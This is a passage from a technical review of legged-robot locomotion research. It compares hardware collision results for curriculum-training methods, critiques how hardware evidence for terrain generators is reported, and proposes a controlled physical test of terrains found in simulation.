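| Foot scuffs | 31.0 ± 24.6 | 14.3 ± 1.5 | 29.0 ± 9.6 |

PSC had the fewest shank contacts for every seed, and 63% fewer than learning progress on average. But it had twice as many foot scuffs as learning progress. The two rows add up to about 40 for PSC and 43 for learning progress, though this is only a rough guide because one row counts crossings and the other counts events. The safety cost includes shanks but not feet, so PSC may have mostly shifted contact from shanks to feet. That still helps if a shank collision does more damage than a scuff.

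Learning progress did better than the ordinary curriculum in simulation, but this advantage did not show up on the real step, where learning progress had slightly more shank contacts. That difference is within the spread between seeds, and the simulated tests counted trunk contact and used policies from a different training system.

In the other test, one PSC policy and one policy from the ordinary curriculum each went up and down a real staircase 50 times. The ordinary policy hit a shank in 33 of the 50 trials and got stuck once, while the PSC policy never did either. The PSC policy also had 7 foot scuffs, compared with 14 for the ordinary policy. Fifty trials without a shank collision are still compatible with a true collision rate as high as about 6%, but the difference between the policies is far too large to be chance variation between trials. It is less clear how much of the difference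 is due to PSC, because the test used only one policy per method and one staircase.

In simulated stair tests, final policies of these two kinds had similar success rates, 87.8% and 86.7%. A tester who looked only at those rates would not have expected such a difference in shank collisions. Both hardware trials measured contacts but not how often the robots fell.

PSC's results suggest that predictions of danger learned in simulation are useful on a real robot, at least for steps and stairs. But these results concern training, and nobody used the critic to choose terrain for a hardware test. PSC also can't discover a kind of terrain that its designers left out. As a next step, Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest generating conditions that expose a policy's weaknesses.

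### Hardware evidence for terrain generators

The evidence is thinner for methods that create new terrain or routes. Parameswaran and colleagues ran their FCTS policy on a physical Boston Dynamics Spot with a depth camera and an onboard computer. They report that the robot crossed a course consisting of a pallet, a raised block and a descent of some stairs, but they don't report the number of attempts or how a baseline policy performed.

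Liu and colleagues deployed a TACL policy on a Unitree Go2. They first trained a policy with terrain heights, then trained another to imitate it using depth images. The paper's main text gives no success counts for the robot, so the deployment shows that the policy can run on hardware, but not that TACL's routes made it more reliable on the robot.

Yu and colleagues' outdoor loop with a Go1 is one of the few hardware comparisons for generated terrain that report counts, and it too tested a training method.

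*World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), which uses hand-set terrain, is an example of better reporting. It lists the dimensions of its obstacles both in simulation and on the real course. The humanoid succeeded in 10 of 10 trials on stepping stones and 9 of 10 each on stairs, gaps and beams. The total of 37 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate between about 80% and 98%.

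### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would be to build some of the terrain a search found and count the robot's falls. Building it does not have to be difficult. For *Locomotion Beyond Feet* (2026), researchers made obstacles for a small humanoid from foam blocks, wooden planks and chairs, then modelled the same objects in simulation. The smooth bumps in the Cassie archive would be harder to make and would probably need machine-cut foam.

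Small errors in building the terrain could affect whether a simulated failure recurs on the physical robot. One policy in *Locomotion Beyond Feet*, designed for a 12-centimetre wall, also climbed walls from 9 to 14 centimetres high. Failures may depend more on exact dimensions, since Cassie's turning fault appeared at only one platform width. The tester should therefore measure the finished terrain and rerun the simulation with those measurements before the robot walks on it.

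*Learning to enhance multi-legged robot on rugged landscapes* (2024) compares how far a many-legged robot moved over time on physical rough terrain and in a MuJoCo copy of the experiment. The results matched closely, but the study only partly addresses whether failures carry over, because it compared distance rather than falls and the terrain was not chosen by a search.

For a walking robot, a reasonable test could go as follows:

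1. Choose ten found terrains on which the controller nearly always falls, keeping only those where the fall recurs in a second simulator and another policy crosses within the robot's limits.
2. Choose ten control terrains with similar heights and slopes on which the same controller nearly always succeeds in simulation.
3. Build all 20 and run the physical robot five times on each, in random order, at the simulated speed and with a safety harness.
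4. Count a terrain as a real failure if the robot falls in at least three of the five runs.

The control terrains are essential because a robot that falls on everything would also fall on the found terrains. A robot that falls 90% of the time on a terrain will meet the three-out-of-five rule 99% of the time, and one that falls 10% of the time will meet it less than 1% of the time. Seven real failures among the found terrains and one among the controls would be fairly strong evidence that the search predicts real falls. If the search had no predictive value, a split at least this lopsided in its favour would occur about 1% of the time.

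The 100 runs would take about 33 minutes of walking at 20 seconds each, so most of the effort would go into building terrain and protecting the robot. A team that cannot risk repeated falls could count shank contacts instead, as ANYbotics did. Contacts are more frequent than falls, so the team would need fewer runs to detect a difference, but terrain that causes contacts may never cause a fall.

Terrain where the simulated robot fails but the real one crosses easily would also be useful. The tester could compare the joint angles and foot contacts recorded on the real robot with those from the simulation to find when they diverge. If the simulated foot caught on an edge that the real foot slid over, for example, the tester could correct the contact settings and rerun the search to avoid that kind of false failure.
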